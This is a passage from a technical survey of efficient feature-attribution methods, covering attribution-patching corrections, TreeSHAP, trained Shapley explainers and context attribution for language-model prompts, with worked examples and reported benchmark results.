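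| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

The corrections work well for most models on the name task but hardly help with facts. On Pythia-410M, the change in activation is so large that a single correction overshoots and doubles the error.

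This version of Integrated Gradients follows each head's activation from a to a′, so with enough steps it should give the exact effect. Yet on Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with ten steps and about 18.5% with 35. Some of the error may therefore arise because the gradients and the patches measure different things, so the table is probably a better guide to how the methods rank than to their absolute accuracy.

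The corrections also lose the main advantage of attribution patching, because each head needs its own backward passes. Zhang and Wang count two per head for the one-step correction and ten for the five-step version. Patching the head directly takes one forward pass and has no approximation error, so it will usually be the better choice when a head's estimate looks doubtful.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, also use direct patches to correct the estimates for components they don't patch. Within one prompt, the errors in the estimates for many components have the same sign. Their method, GUIDED-AP, patches a small sample of components, some with high estimates and some with low, and adds the sample's median error to the estimates for all the unpatched components. It uses its remaining patches on the components with the highest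 estimates.

With 256 patches for a layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the remaining error was about 1% of the total effect. That error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time was used only to patch the neurons with the highest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When the median error came from the highest estimates alone, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

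Zhang and colleagues also tried learning each component's typical error from earlier prompts. This cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual prompts but raised it by 52% for one model on the name task.

### Finding circuits

Researchers often use these scores to find a circuit, a small part of the network that can perform a task by itself. They test a circuit by keeping its connections and replacing the activations on all the others with those from the contrasting prompt. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections, so patching each one separately is slow. EAP-IG, a method from Hanna and colleagues, scores them by combining attribution patching with Integrated Gradients. It moves the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other, so all the connections share the same gradients and five steps are enough. Across six tasks, its circuits preserved the model's behaviour at least as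 well as those from plain attribution patching, although circuits from full patching were sometimes better than both.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them. Methods based on attribution patching and methods that learn which connections to keep were among the best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that on this benchmark, methods differ mainly in how they rank MLPs.

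Finding a good circuit and estimating each component's effect are different goals. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduced GIM, which changes how gradients pass through attention in order to find better circuits. When Zhang and Wang used GIM to estimate the effects of individual components, it was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

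## Paying the cost once: tree algorithms and trained explainers

Sampling and gradient methods start from scratch for every prediction, which wastes computation when a model makes thousands of predictions a day. If the model has a convenient structure, as decision trees do, an algorithm can use it to compute exact scores quickly. For other models, an analyst can train a second model to produce the scores.

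### Exact scores for tree models

A decision tree tests one feature at each split and sends the input left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Random forests average the outputs of many trees, and boosted trees add them up. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for these models without sampling.

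The original version finds the value of a coalition, v(S), by following the input down the tree. It takes the input's own branch at splits on kept features and both branches at splits on missing features, weighting each by the share of training rows that went that way. v(S) is the weighted average of the leaf values it reaches.

Repeating this for every coalition would take time proportional to T × L × 2^d, for T trees with up to L leaves and d features. TreeSHAP instead goes down each tree once, tracking what share of the coalitions of each size would reach each branch, because the Shapley weights depend on coalition size. Whether an input reaches a leaf depends only on the features tested along the path to it, and a path in a tree of depth D tests at most D features, so the time is proportional to T × L × D². The scores for separate trees are then added together.

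For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds per prediction. This is faster than leave-one-out in the reference case with a fixed baseline, and the result has no sampling noise.

A second version of TreeSHAP uses background replacement. According to *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021), its running time is proportional to T × L × R, where R is the number of background rows. With 100 rows and trees of depth 10, the two versions need a similar number of steps.

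The original version is exact only for its own value function, which approximates conditional replacement. Zhou, Chen and Hu point out in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) that it treats a missing feature at a split as independent of the kept features, given the splits above it. In the example of the two correlated default records, the model returns 10 points if the credit bureau has a record and ignores the bank's record, which matches the bureau's for 90% of people. If the tree splits only on the bureau's record, the algorithm gives that record 5 points and the bank's 0, as background replacement does. If the tree splits first on the bank's record and then on the bureau's, the algorithm gives the bureau's record 3 points and the bank's 2, as conditional replacement does. Both trees make the same prediction for everyone, so the scores differ only because of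 how the trees are arranged.

### Following a single path

An older method for trees, by Ando Saabas, is faster still. It records the average output of the training rows that reach each node, follows the input from the top of the tree to its leaf, and credits each change in the average to the feature the tree has just split on. The resulting scores, called conditional feature contributions, add up to the difference between the tree's prediction and the average at the top. However, they use only the order of features along the path, whereas Shapley values average over all orders.

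Lundberg, Erion and Lee illustrate the problem using a tree that predicts a risk of 80 for people with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The average risk is 20 overall, 40 among people with a fever, and 80 among people with both symptoms. If the tree splits on fever first, fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40, though the two are equally important. Their second model adds 10 points for a cough, and its tree splits on cough first.

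| Model | First split | Path score: fever | Path score: cough | Shapley value: fever | Shapley value: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 for both symptoms | Fever | 20 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| The same, plus 10 for a cough | Cough | 40 | 25 | 30 | 35 |

Cough matters more in the second model, but its path score falls from 40 to 25.

When features have to occur together, the method gives too much credit to splits near the leaves, and the bias grows with depth. Suppose an output of 80 requires ten independent features that each occur in half of people. For someone with all ten, the last split gets 40 points and the first gets less than 0.1, while the Shapley value of each feature is about 8. When features are redundant, the method gives too much credit to splits near the root. Suppose the output is 10 for anyone with either or both of two independent default records, and half of people have each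 one. The average output is then 7.5. For someone with both records, the path ends after the first, which gets all 2.5 points of the difference from the average, while the Shapley value of each record is 1.25.

Averaging over many trees reduces the bias because different trees split in different orders. In the first fever model, adding a tree that splits on cough first brings the average path scores to 30 each. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) shows that path scores converge to Shapley values as the number of random, fully grown trees with yes-or-no features approaches infinity. Real forests are finite, and their trees tend to split on the strongest features first.

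Loecher and Wu (2021), in *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems*, compared the two kinds of score on 164 classification datasets and found them very strongly correlated for both random forests and boosted trees. Lai (2022), in *Explainable Scores For Randomized Tree Ensembles*, a summary of joint work with Loecher, says that the bias seen in single trees almost disappears in these ensembles.

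However, the study calculated a separate correlation for each feature across cases. If a feature's path score were always half its Shapley value, the correlation would be perfect, yet the feature could rank too low in every explanation. The results are therefore better evidence for using path scores to track one feature over many predictions than to choose the main reasons for one decision. Path scores do take far less computation, though. For the 1,000 trees above, they need about 10,000 steps, compared with up to 100 million for TreeSHAP. At 0.08 seconds per prediction, TreeSHAP would take 22 hours to explain a million predictions.

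### Setting the error in advance

Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, compute Shapley values for models whose output is a product with one factor per feature, or a weighted sum of such products. In the simplest case, feature j multiplies the output by uⱼ when present and leaves it unchanged when absent. The Shapley value is then

φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) × ∫₀¹ Π (1 − t + t uⱼ) dt, with the product over every feature j except i

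With two features whose factors are 2 and 3, the output rises from 1 to 6. The formula gives the first feature 1 × ∫(1 + 2t) dt = 2 and the second 2 × ∫(1 + t) dt = 3, which add up to the rise of 5.

QuadraSHAP calculates the integral as a weighted sum over selected values of t. Using d/2 values, rounded up, gives the exact answer. Using fewer introduces an error whose upper bound shrinks geometrically as values are added. The program can calculate this bound from the factors beforehand, so the user sets the largest acceptable error for any feature, and the program uses enough values to guarantee that no feature's error exceeds it.

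The largest test used a survival model for brain tumour patients with 396,065 features, each a measurement of chemical marks on DNA. The exact calculation used 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient on a graphics processor. With a tolerance of one in a million, 41 to 53 points were enough and the time fell to 0.36 seconds. Raising the tolerance to 0.1 saved only another hundredth of a second.

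The guarantee does not cover rounding errors or the error from using just 30 background patients to represent the population. The latter is probably much larger than a millionth. The timings also exclude constructing the points, which the program can reuse. This kind of survival model adds up its features on a logarithmic scale, so exact scores for the logarithm of the risk would take only one multiplication per feature.

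QuadraSHAP also works for trees, because each leaf is a product of yes-or-no tests. A leaf at depth 10 needs at most five points. Most neural networks don't have this product structure, so they need a different approach.

### Training a surrogate on low-order terms

*PDD-SHAP* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2022) replaces the model with a sum of simple functions, one for each feature, one for each pair, and so on up to a chosen group size. To fit the function for a pair, the method fixes the two features at their values in one background row, averages the model's output over all the background rows, and subtracts the functions already fitted for each feature alone. It repeats this for every background row and trains a small regression tree to predict the results. To score a feature, it splits the value of each function equally among the features in it and adds up that feature's shares. Explaining a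 new prediction doesn't require running the original model.

Gevaert and Saeys tested the method on five datasets with 9 to 82 features. With functions of up to two features, its scores explained about 90% or more of the variation in sampled Shapley values on most datasets. The rank correlations were generally higher, so the order of the features was more reliable than the size of the scores. On the abalone dataset, accuracy kept improving when they allowed functions of more features.

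### Training a network to produce the scores

FastSHAP trains a neural network, called an explainer, that takes an input and returns all its Shapley values in one forward pass. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a way to train it without knowing any correct Shapley values:

1. Pick a random training row and a random coalition S, with the same probabilities as KernelSHAP.
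2. Use the explainer to predict a score for every feature in the row.
3. Compute v(S) − v(none) and compare it with the sum of the predicted scores for the features in S.
4. Adjust the explainer to reduce the squared difference, then repeat with another row and coalition.

KernelSHAP solves this regression separately for each input, while FastSHAP trains a network to solve it for all the training inputs at once. With enough data, a flexible enough network and scores that add up correctly, the best solution gives exact Shapley values. To make the scores add up, FastSHAP can divide any gap equally among the features. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never increases the total squared error.

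On four tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, sampling methods needed about 200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match the accuracy FastSHAP reaches in a single pass.

An explainer can also learn directly from rough Shapley estimates. In the four-feature example, one random order gives feature 1 a score of 10 or 0 with equal probability, although its Shapley value is 5. If an explainer predicts p for many similar cases, its average squared error is

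½(10 − p)² + ½p² = (p − 5)² + 25

The error is smallest when p = 5, so the explainer learns the right score even though every label is off by 5 points. The 25 comes from noise in the labels, which slows training and which no prediction can reduce. If the labels were biased and averaged 6 instead, the explainer would converge to 6, which is the wrong score.

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *Stochastic Amortization*, using images divided into 196 patches. Their explainer was more accurate than the labels it was trained on, even when each label came from only 512 KernelSHAP samples. Its accuracy was similar to that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples. Labels from an estimator with known bias gave poor results, as expected. With equal computing time, FastSHAP was about as accurate as training on noisy labels. Covert and colleagues warn that very noisy labels could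 make training ineffective, and that it is hard to predict how many samples the labels need.

### The break-even point

Training pays off once the time saved on explanations exceeds the training time:

break-even number = training time / (time per explanation with the alternative − time per explanation with the trained method)

The table applies this formula to the published running times. The PDD-SHAP rows use functions of up to two features, and the FastSHAP rows are for two image datasets.

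| Trained method and data | Training time | Alternative | Alternative's time per explanation | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDD-SHAP, house prices (10 features) | 1.6 seconds | Subset sampling | 0.07 seconds | 25 |
| PDD-SHAP, superconductors (82 features) | 2 minutes | Antithetic (paired) sampling | 0.10 seconds | 1,240 |
| FastSHAP, Imagenette | 2.4 hours | KernelSHAP | 65 seconds | 135 |
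| FastSHAP, CIFAR-10 | 11.6 hours | KernelSHAP | 27 seconds | 1,530 |
| FastSHAP, Imagenette | 2.4 hours | Integrated Gradients | 0.06 seconds | 166,000 |
| FastSHAP, CIFAR-10 | 11.6 hours | Integrated Gradients | 0.05 seconds | 797,000 |

The formula compares only time, but the methods also differ in accuracy, and Integrated Gradients doesn't estimate the same quantity. The explainer has to be retrained whenever the original model is, so the formula should count only the explanations made between updates.

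In the reference case, PDD-SHAP would fit 5,050 functions for single features and pairs. Each takes 100 × 100 model evaluations, so the total is about 50 million, or 14 hours. KernelSHAP's default takes 225 seconds per explanation, so PDD-SHAP would save time after about 225 explanations. But if features interact only in pairs, as this version of PDD-SHAP assumes, the two-sided average is exact and takes 20 seconds per explanation. PDD-SHAP would save time over that method only after about 2,500 explanations.

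Training on noisy labels can become worthwhile much sooner, because the labels are estimates the analyst might have computed anyway. Covert and colleagues used 2,440 KernelSHAP samples per image for one group of images. For another group, they used 2,257 per image and trained an explainer in the time saved. The explainer had the lower error at every dataset size they tried, from 250 to 10,000 images.

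### When the data change

FastSHAP's guarantee of exact scores covers only inputs like those in its training data. Covert and colleagues found that their explainer also worked on new images, but these came from the same dataset, so the test provides little evidence of how well it would work if the data changed.

Suppose nobody in the training data has both default records. An explainer that gives 10 points to whichever record is present would be exactly right on that data. The bank later starts copying the bureau's defaults into its own files, so many applicants have both. For an applicant with both records and neither of the other two features, the Shapley values are 5, 5, 0 and 0, but the explainer could return 10, 10, 0 and 0.

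These scores add up to 20 while the output changes by only 10, so checking the sum would reveal the error. But if FastSHAP first divides the gap equally among the four features, the scores become 7.5, 7.5, −2.5 and −2.5. These add up correctly, but two features that played no part now have negative scores. An analyst should check the sum before making this correction.

Errors like these matter most when someone uses the scores to detect changes in the data, because the explainer is least reliable on the changed inputs they are trying to detect. Its scores can point to the wrong feature or fail to show the change. For example, the regression trees in PDD-SHAP give the same output for any value beyond their last split. In the earlier linear model, each missed payment adds 2 points and the average applicant has missed 0.5. If nobody in the training data missed more than five payments, the surrogate's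 score can't exceed 2 × (5 − 0.5) = 9, even for an applicant who has missed ten and should get 19. TreeSHAP avoids this problem because it works on the model itself, and *Explanation Shift* (2022) uses it to detect changes in tabular data.

*Selective Explanations* (2024) offers a partial remedy for inaccurate scores from trained explainers. The method predicts which inputs will get such scores and runs extra model evaluations only on those, combining the explainer's scores with sampled estimates. This improved the worst explanations in tests on language models and tabular data. For monitoring, though, the method would also have to recognise inaccurate scores on inputs unlike any it had seen before.

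## Finding which parts of a prompt mattered to a language model

Trained explainers suit models that score the same list of features repeatedly. A language model, however, gets a different prompt each time, and its features are pieces of text. A typical prompt holds a question and some documents from a search system, and the person checking the answer wants to know which sentences or documents the answer came from. Researchers call the task of finding them context attribution.

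The usual method keeps the model's response fixed, deletes one sentence from the prompt and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model produces exactly that response. If deleting a sentence cuts the probability from 80% to 20%, the sentence scores ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. This is a leave-one-out score in which v(S) is the log-probability given the question and the sentences in S.

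Deleting part of a prompt doesn't require choosing a baseline to replace it, because a language model accepts a shorter prompt, although the remaining sentences may refer to the deleted text. One forward pass over the shortened prompt and the original response gives the probability of every word in that response, so the model doesn't have to generate a new one.

### The cost for 500 sentences

A forward pass takes longer for a longer prompt, so counting tokens makes more sense here than counting model evaluations. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the common approximation of two arithmetic operations per token for each of the model's parameters. If a prompt has n sentences of T tokens each, leave-one-out scoring takes n runs on prompts of n − 1 sentences, or n(n − 1)T tokens.

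Sentences in their Wikipedia datasets average about 30 tokens, so a prompt of 500 sentences has about 15,000. Scoring all 500 sentences means processing 500 × 499 × 30 = 7.5 million tokens, about 500 times as many as processing the prompt once. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is about 10^18 operations. Hardware that sustains 3 × 10^14 operations a second would take 58 minutes to score the sentences and seven seconds to process the prompt once.

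### Caching, coarse-to-fine search and proxy models

AttriBoT combines several ways of reducing this computation. One is to reuse results from the first pass. For each token, every layer of a language model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which the model uses to process later tokens. They depend only on the text up to that token, so deleting sentence 400 leaves the keys and values for the first 399 sentences unchanged. The program only has to recompute what comes after the deletion, which is half the prompt on average. The scores stay the same apart from rounding. In practice, caching made scoring 1.6 times as fast, rather than the twofold speedup expected from halving the computation.

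Coarse-to-fine search first scores each paragraph by deleting it, then joins the few highest-scoring paragraphs into a short prompt and scores their sentences one by one. If the 500 sentences form 50 paragraphs and the search keeps five, it uses 735,000 tokens for the paragraphs and 73,500 for the sentences, about a ninth of what scoring every sentence in the full prompt would use. The method assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, the correlation between paragraph scores and these sums was 0.97. The assumption fails when two paragraphs state the same fact, because each then scores near zero and the search may discard both.

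Using a smaller model as a proxy reduces computation the most. The proxy scores the sentences in place of the target, which is the model whose response needs explaining. It only computes how likely the target's response is with and without each sentence. A proxy with 8 billion parameters takes about a ninth of the computation of a 70-billion-parameter target, and one with 1 billion takes about a seventieth.

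A compromise is to rank all the sentences with the proxy and rescore only the best with the target. If the prompt is cut down to the top ten sentences, rescoring them takes 10 × 9 × 30 = 2,700 tokens on the target. But this method misses any important sentence that the proxy ranked too low. With HotpotQA prompts of about 41 sentences, the ten that an 8-billion-parameter proxy ranked highest included 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores under the target.

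The table applies the paper's formulas to the 500-sentence prompt, excluding the first pass over the full text. It converts the proxies' tokens into the number of tokens the target could process with the same computation.

| Method | Equivalent target tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 7,485,000 | 58 minutes |
| With caching | 3,743,000 | 29 minutes |
| Coarse-to-fine, keeping 5 of 50 paragraphs | 809,000 | 6 minutes |
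| 8-billion-parameter proxy | 855,000 | 7 minutes |
| The same proxy, then the target on the top 10 | 858,000 | 7 minutes |
| Caching, coarse-to-fine and 8-billion proxy | 46,000 | 22 seconds |
| Caching, coarse-to-fine and 1-billion proxy | 5,800 | 3 seconds |

Liu and colleagues measured speed-ups of more than 300 times, which made scoring a response 30 times faster than generating it. They judged accuracy by how high the faster ranking placed the target model's most important sentences. With a Llama model as the target, AttriBoT had the best accuracy for its running time on all three datasets. On HotpotQA, they also compared the rankings with sentences people had marked as important, and a 300-fold speed-up lowered the ranking's precision by only 10%.

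These prompts averaged between 1,200 and 4,100 tokens, because computing exact scores for comparison was impractical on longer ones. The 500-sentence figures therefore extrapolate the compute formulas to prompts much longer than those on which anyone has checked the accuracy. For questions that depend on a small part of the prompt, Liu and colleagues recommend keeping three to five paragraphs or sentences.

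### Random deletions and interactions

ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, works much like LIME. It deletes random subsets of the sentences and uses Lasso to fit a linear model to the log-odds of the response. Lasso sets most of the model's coefficients to exactly zero.

An ordinary regression would need at least 500 runs for 500 sentences. A Lasso can work with far fewer if only a few sentences matter, since by standard theory the number of runs needed grows with the number of relevant sentences and only logarithmically with the total. If each run keeps half the prompt, 100 runs use 750,000 tokens, a tenth of what exact leave-one-out uses. The Lasso is less accurate when many sentences each matter a little, because it drops small effects or needs many more runs to find them.

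Liu and colleagues found that AttriBoT could match ContextCite's agreement with leave-one-out scores using orders of magnitude less compute. But this comparison puts ContextCite at a disadvantage. When each sentence is present or absent independently of the others, a linear fit without a penalty converges to the average effect of removing a sentence from prompts that already lack others. This average differs from the leave-one-out score whenever sentences interact. Unlike the leave-one-out score, it still gives credit to a sentence that has a duplicate.

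Neither method shows which sentences work together. Answering "Where was the director of this film born?" may require one sentence that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. Leave-one-out gives each sentence full credit for the answer but doesn't show that the answer depends on using them together. Testing every pair among 500 sentences would mean testing 124,750 combinations.

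SPEX, published in 2025 by Justin Kang, Landon Butler and colleagues, finds interactions without testing every combination. It assumes that only a few interactions are large and deletes sentences in patterns borrowed from error-correcting codes, so that the groups of sentences responsible can be identified from the combined results. It handles prompts with around 1,000 pieces but needs tens of thousands of runs. For the 500-sentence example, 20,000 runs, each on half the prompt, would take 150 million tokens, 20 times as many as exact leave-one-out.

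ProxySPEX, a later method from the same team, needs about a tenth as many runs. It fits boosted decision trees to the deletion results and extracts the interactions from the trees, much as OddSHAP does. This relies on large groups of interacting sentences containing smaller groups or single sentences that also have an effect. The trees can miss a pair of sentences that have an effect only together, because splitting on either sentence alone doesn't improve the fit.

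### Estimating every score from a few heavy calls

Every method so far needs more computation as the number of sentences grows. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under one assumption, the number of model calls can depend only on the error the user allows.

Their method gives each token a deletion weight between 0, which keeps it, and 1, which removes it. At a weight of 0.3, for instance, every attention head multiplies the token's usual share of attention by 0.7 and rescales the shares so that they still add up to 1. The response's log-probability then becomes a smooth function of the weights, and a Taylor series gives the effect of deleting token i:

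effect of deleting i = first-order term + second-order term + third-order term + …

One backward pass gives the first-order terms for all tokens. These terms alone make up the ordinary gradient estimate, which fails where the output has saturated. The higher-order terms correct this estimate, but they have too many coefficients to compute directly. With 15,000 tokens, the second-order coefficients form a table A with 225 million entries. Only the diagonal entries Aᵢᵢ affect leave-one-out scores, because the others describe deleting two tokens together.

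We can estimate the diagonal from calls in random directions, without computing the whole table. Suppose there are two tokens, with a and c on the diagonal and b in the other two places. A call in the direction (1, 1) returns a + b for the first token, and a call in the direction (1, −1) returns a − b. Their average is a. With many tokens and random directions, the off-diagonal entries cancel on average, leaving the diagonal. Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers so that the same approach works for higher orders. They also estimate how noisy each token's result is and run ordinary deletions for the noisiest tokens.

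The assumption, called stability, limits the size of the Taylor coefficients. If T⁽ʳ⁾ is the collection of all coefficients of order r, and ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, then stability requires

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ, for every B > 0 and every order r ≥ 1

The guarantee uses B = 4, so the limit on the coefficients falls by a factor of four with each order. The error in every score is then at most ε × α(4) with 99% probability, after a number of calls proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε.

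Prompt length can still affect the number of calls through α(4), even though it doesn't appear in this formula. If every second-order coefficient were 0.001, their combined size would be 0.001 × n for a prompt of n tokens, or 15 for 15,000 tokens. The number of calls is independent of length only if α(4) doesn't grow with the prompt, which requires interactions to be rare or to weaken as prompts get longer.

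Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method that learns about the model only through calls of this type can do better by more than a constant factor. The proof uses functions with only second-order terms, for which the task reduces to estimating the diagonal of a matrix from its products with chosen vectors. A method that exploits the model's internal structure in some other way could still do better.

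Each call takes more time and memory than an ordinary run because it includes a backward pass and computes derivatives up to order N, which multiplies the time by roughly N log N and the memory by N. For an error of 1% of α(4), N is between 3 and 4. At that error and 99% confidence, the constants in the proof give roughly 114,000 calls, so for a prompt with fewer pieces than that, the algorithm would delete each piece in turn. Constants in proofs are often larger than necessary, and the experiment used far fewer calls.

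In that experiment, Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, a question and 12 short passages, one of which held the answer. They used the gradient to identify this passage and scored it by simply deleting it. They then estimated the scores of the other 11 from eight calls to the model, and repeated this 128 times. The estimates varied less than those from an earlier sketching method with the same number of calls, and the measured size of the coefficients fell over the first four orders, as stability requires. They call the test a proof of concept and note that deleting all 12 passages in turn may be faster. The test doesn't show how α(4) changes with length, which the method's main advantage depends on.

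### How well one model's scores match another's

The methods in the table that need the least compute rely on the assumption that a small model reacts to deletions as the large one does. Users of commercial models often have to use such a proxy, because some providers don't reveal log-probabilities. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on eleven models and found much weaker agreement than Liu and colleagues did. In the table, r² is the squared correlation, the share of the variation in one model's scores that a straight-line fit to the other's scores explains.

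| | Liu and colleagues | Chlenski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 70B and smaller Llama models | All 55 pairs of eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models |
| Questions | Open questions with short answers in the text | Yes-or-no questions about a passage |
| Score | Fall in the log-probability of the target's response | Change in the log-odds of one answer over the other |
| r² for sentences | 0.88 with the 8B proxy, 0.77 with the 1B proxy | Median 0.45, from 0.03 to 0.83 |

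The second study covered 27,516 deletions from 3,270 prompts. Repeating the measurements gave an r² of at least 0.91, so random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement. In tests of 10,000 single-word deletions per model, the median r² was only 0.17.

The difference is partly due to whether the proxy and target come from the same model family. Liu and colleagues used proxies that shared most of their design and training data with the target, and accuracy fell somewhat when they used a Mistral or Qwen model to explain Llama. The best pair in the second study, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, also came from one family. But a shared family isn't enough, since Qwen 7B and Qwen 14B reached only 0.56.

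The type of question probably matters too. If the answer is a name that appears in only one sentence, deleting that sentence makes the name hard for any model to guess, so both models' scores jump. If the deleted sentence held the evidence for a yes-or-no answer, a model can still answer from what it learned in training or by guessing, and different models may favor different answers.

A few large scores can also be enough to produce a high correlation. Suppose a prompt has 40 sentences. One scores 10 with both models, and the other 39 have random scores that are unrelated between the models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation is about 0.91, although the models agree only on the one important sentence. Proxies could therefore be reliable for finding the main source of an answer but useless for ranking the other sentences.

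Chlenski and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used Qwen 2.5 14B to explain GPT-4o. They sorted the prompts by how strongly one sentence supported Qwen's answer. In the top third, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for counting shared words and 29% for chance. In the other two-thirds, it succeeded 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help predict when it would succeed, so the size of the top score is a better guide.

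Similar answers from two models are weak evidence that the same parts of the prompt mattered to both. The median r² between models was 0.72 for their predictions and 0.45 for their sentence scores. This difference arose largely because most models gave the right answer, and it almost disappeared among prompts with the same correct answer.

Attention weights did worst. Averaged over the network, they were nearly the same from one open model to another, with a median r² of 0.90, but they explained only about 0.2% of the variation in the deletion scores. The test was hard for attention because attention weights are never negative, whereas a deletion can push the answer towards yes or towards no. In the AttriBoT experiments, which only required finding the most important sentences, ranking them by attention was competitive for Qwen 2.5 72B but not for Llama 70B.

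### When two passages state the same fact

Search systems often return several documents that repeat one another. If two passages both contain the answer, leave-one-out gives both a score of about zero, as it did with the two default records in the four-feature example.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, give an example with ten sentences. The question asks for the standard dose of a painkiller under the latest protocol and who issued it. Two sentences give the new dose and two name the person responsible.

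| Sentence | Leave-one-out | Sampled Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is now 8 mg | 0 | 0.7 |
| The 8 mg dose is in force | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Gu Ning issued the update | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gu Ning issued the 8 mg adjustment | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| The old 5 mg clause no longer applies | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| An old manual gives 5 mg | −1 | −0.8 |
| Corridor lights dim after 22:00 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Leave-one-out gives the four sentences that answer the question about the same score as the note on corridor lighting, so a program that kept only the highest-scoring sentences could easily discard the answer.

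Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates before scoring. This works for copied text but is harder when two passages state the same fact in different words. Deleting suspected duplicates together also works if the analyst can identify them.

The two-sided average is another remedy, and it takes very little extra computation for a language model. For 500 sentences, the extra runs with one sentence each add 15,000 tokens, or 0.2% of the tokens that exact leave-one-out needs, plus the question and response in each run. Two passages that state the same fact then share the credit equally, as the default records did. If any one of three passages is enough to raise the log-probability by 10, each gets 5, which is more than its Shapley value of 3.3, but none gets zero. A sentence may make little sense alone, though, and the run with that sentence alone then misses what it contributes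 in context.

### Leave-one-out or Shapley values for retrieved documents

When a prompt has no duplicates, Shapley values are often only slightly better than leave-one-out. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to estimate how useful any set of sentences is for answering a question, then used it to rank sentences by both methods. On HotpotQA, a relevant sentence ranked above an irrelevant one 78.4% of the time with sampled Shapley values and 77.9% with leave-one-out. Both methods kept 84% of the relevant sentences when half of all sentences were discarded. The difference was even smaller on MS MARCO, a set of search queries.

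In a harder test, they hid five facts in a long text and counted how often all five survived pruning. The table averages the results from keeping 10%, 20% and 30% of the sentences.

| Method | All five facts kept |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 68.5% |
| Shapley, 50 random orders | 65.5% |
| Shapley, 200 orders | 68.1% |
| Shapley, 500 orders | 68.7% |
| Shapley, 1,000 orders | 68.8% |

Leave-one-out and each random order in Shapley sampling need one new evaluation per sentence, so Shapley sampling took about 500 times as many evaluations to match leave-one-out. With fewer orders, its noise caused more error than leave-one-out's bias. Chen and colleagues had trained the network to separate relevant from irrelevant sentences by their Shapley values, which should have favoured the Shapley ranking. But the network is far simpler than a language model and may contain weaker interactions.

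Shapley values are easier to justify when the scores decide how to divide credit or money. In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) want AI search engines to pay the publishers whose pages they use. If two publishers report the same fact, leave-one-out would pay neither, and the payments wouldn't add up to the value of the answer. But computing exact Shapley values for six documents requires generating and grading answers for all 64 subsets.

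MaxShapley avoids these runs by changing the value function. A language model splits the finished answer into key points and rates how well each document supports each point. The value of a set of documents is its highest rating for each point, averaged over the points. Sorting the ratings for each point then gives exact Shapley values. Suppose three documents support a point with ratings of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. All three share the first 0.4, which gives each 0.13, and the two better ones share the remaining 0.5, for totals of 0.13, 0.38 and 0.38. Leave-one-out with the same ratings would give all three zero, because removing any one leaves a document rated 0.9.

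Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions with six documents each, after checking by hand which documents were relevant. On MuSiQue, whose questions need facts from two documents, MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens that full Shapley values needed. The overlap between its top documents and the relevant ones was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality. Leave-one-out was less accurate than MaxShapley on all three datasets.

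Besides duplicates, unstable grading may help explain that last result. To produce the leave-one-out scores, a language model graded a newly written answer after each deletion. In one case, two answers that meant the same to human readers received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0. A difference between two grades can therefore reflect wording instead of the missing document. Scoring a fixed response by its log-probability avoids this problem but requires access to the model's probabilities.

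MaxShapley also differs from the deletion methods in that it measures whether a document supports the answer, not whether the model used it. If the model had already learned a fact in training, deleting the document that states it would not change the answer, but MaxShapley would still give the document credit. That may be fair to a publisher, but it would mislead someone trying to find out why the model gave a wrong answer. For that purpose, it is better to remove duplicates from the prompt and use leave-one-out, with the two-sided average as a check for any duplicates that remain.

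## Checking a cheap estimate before relying on it

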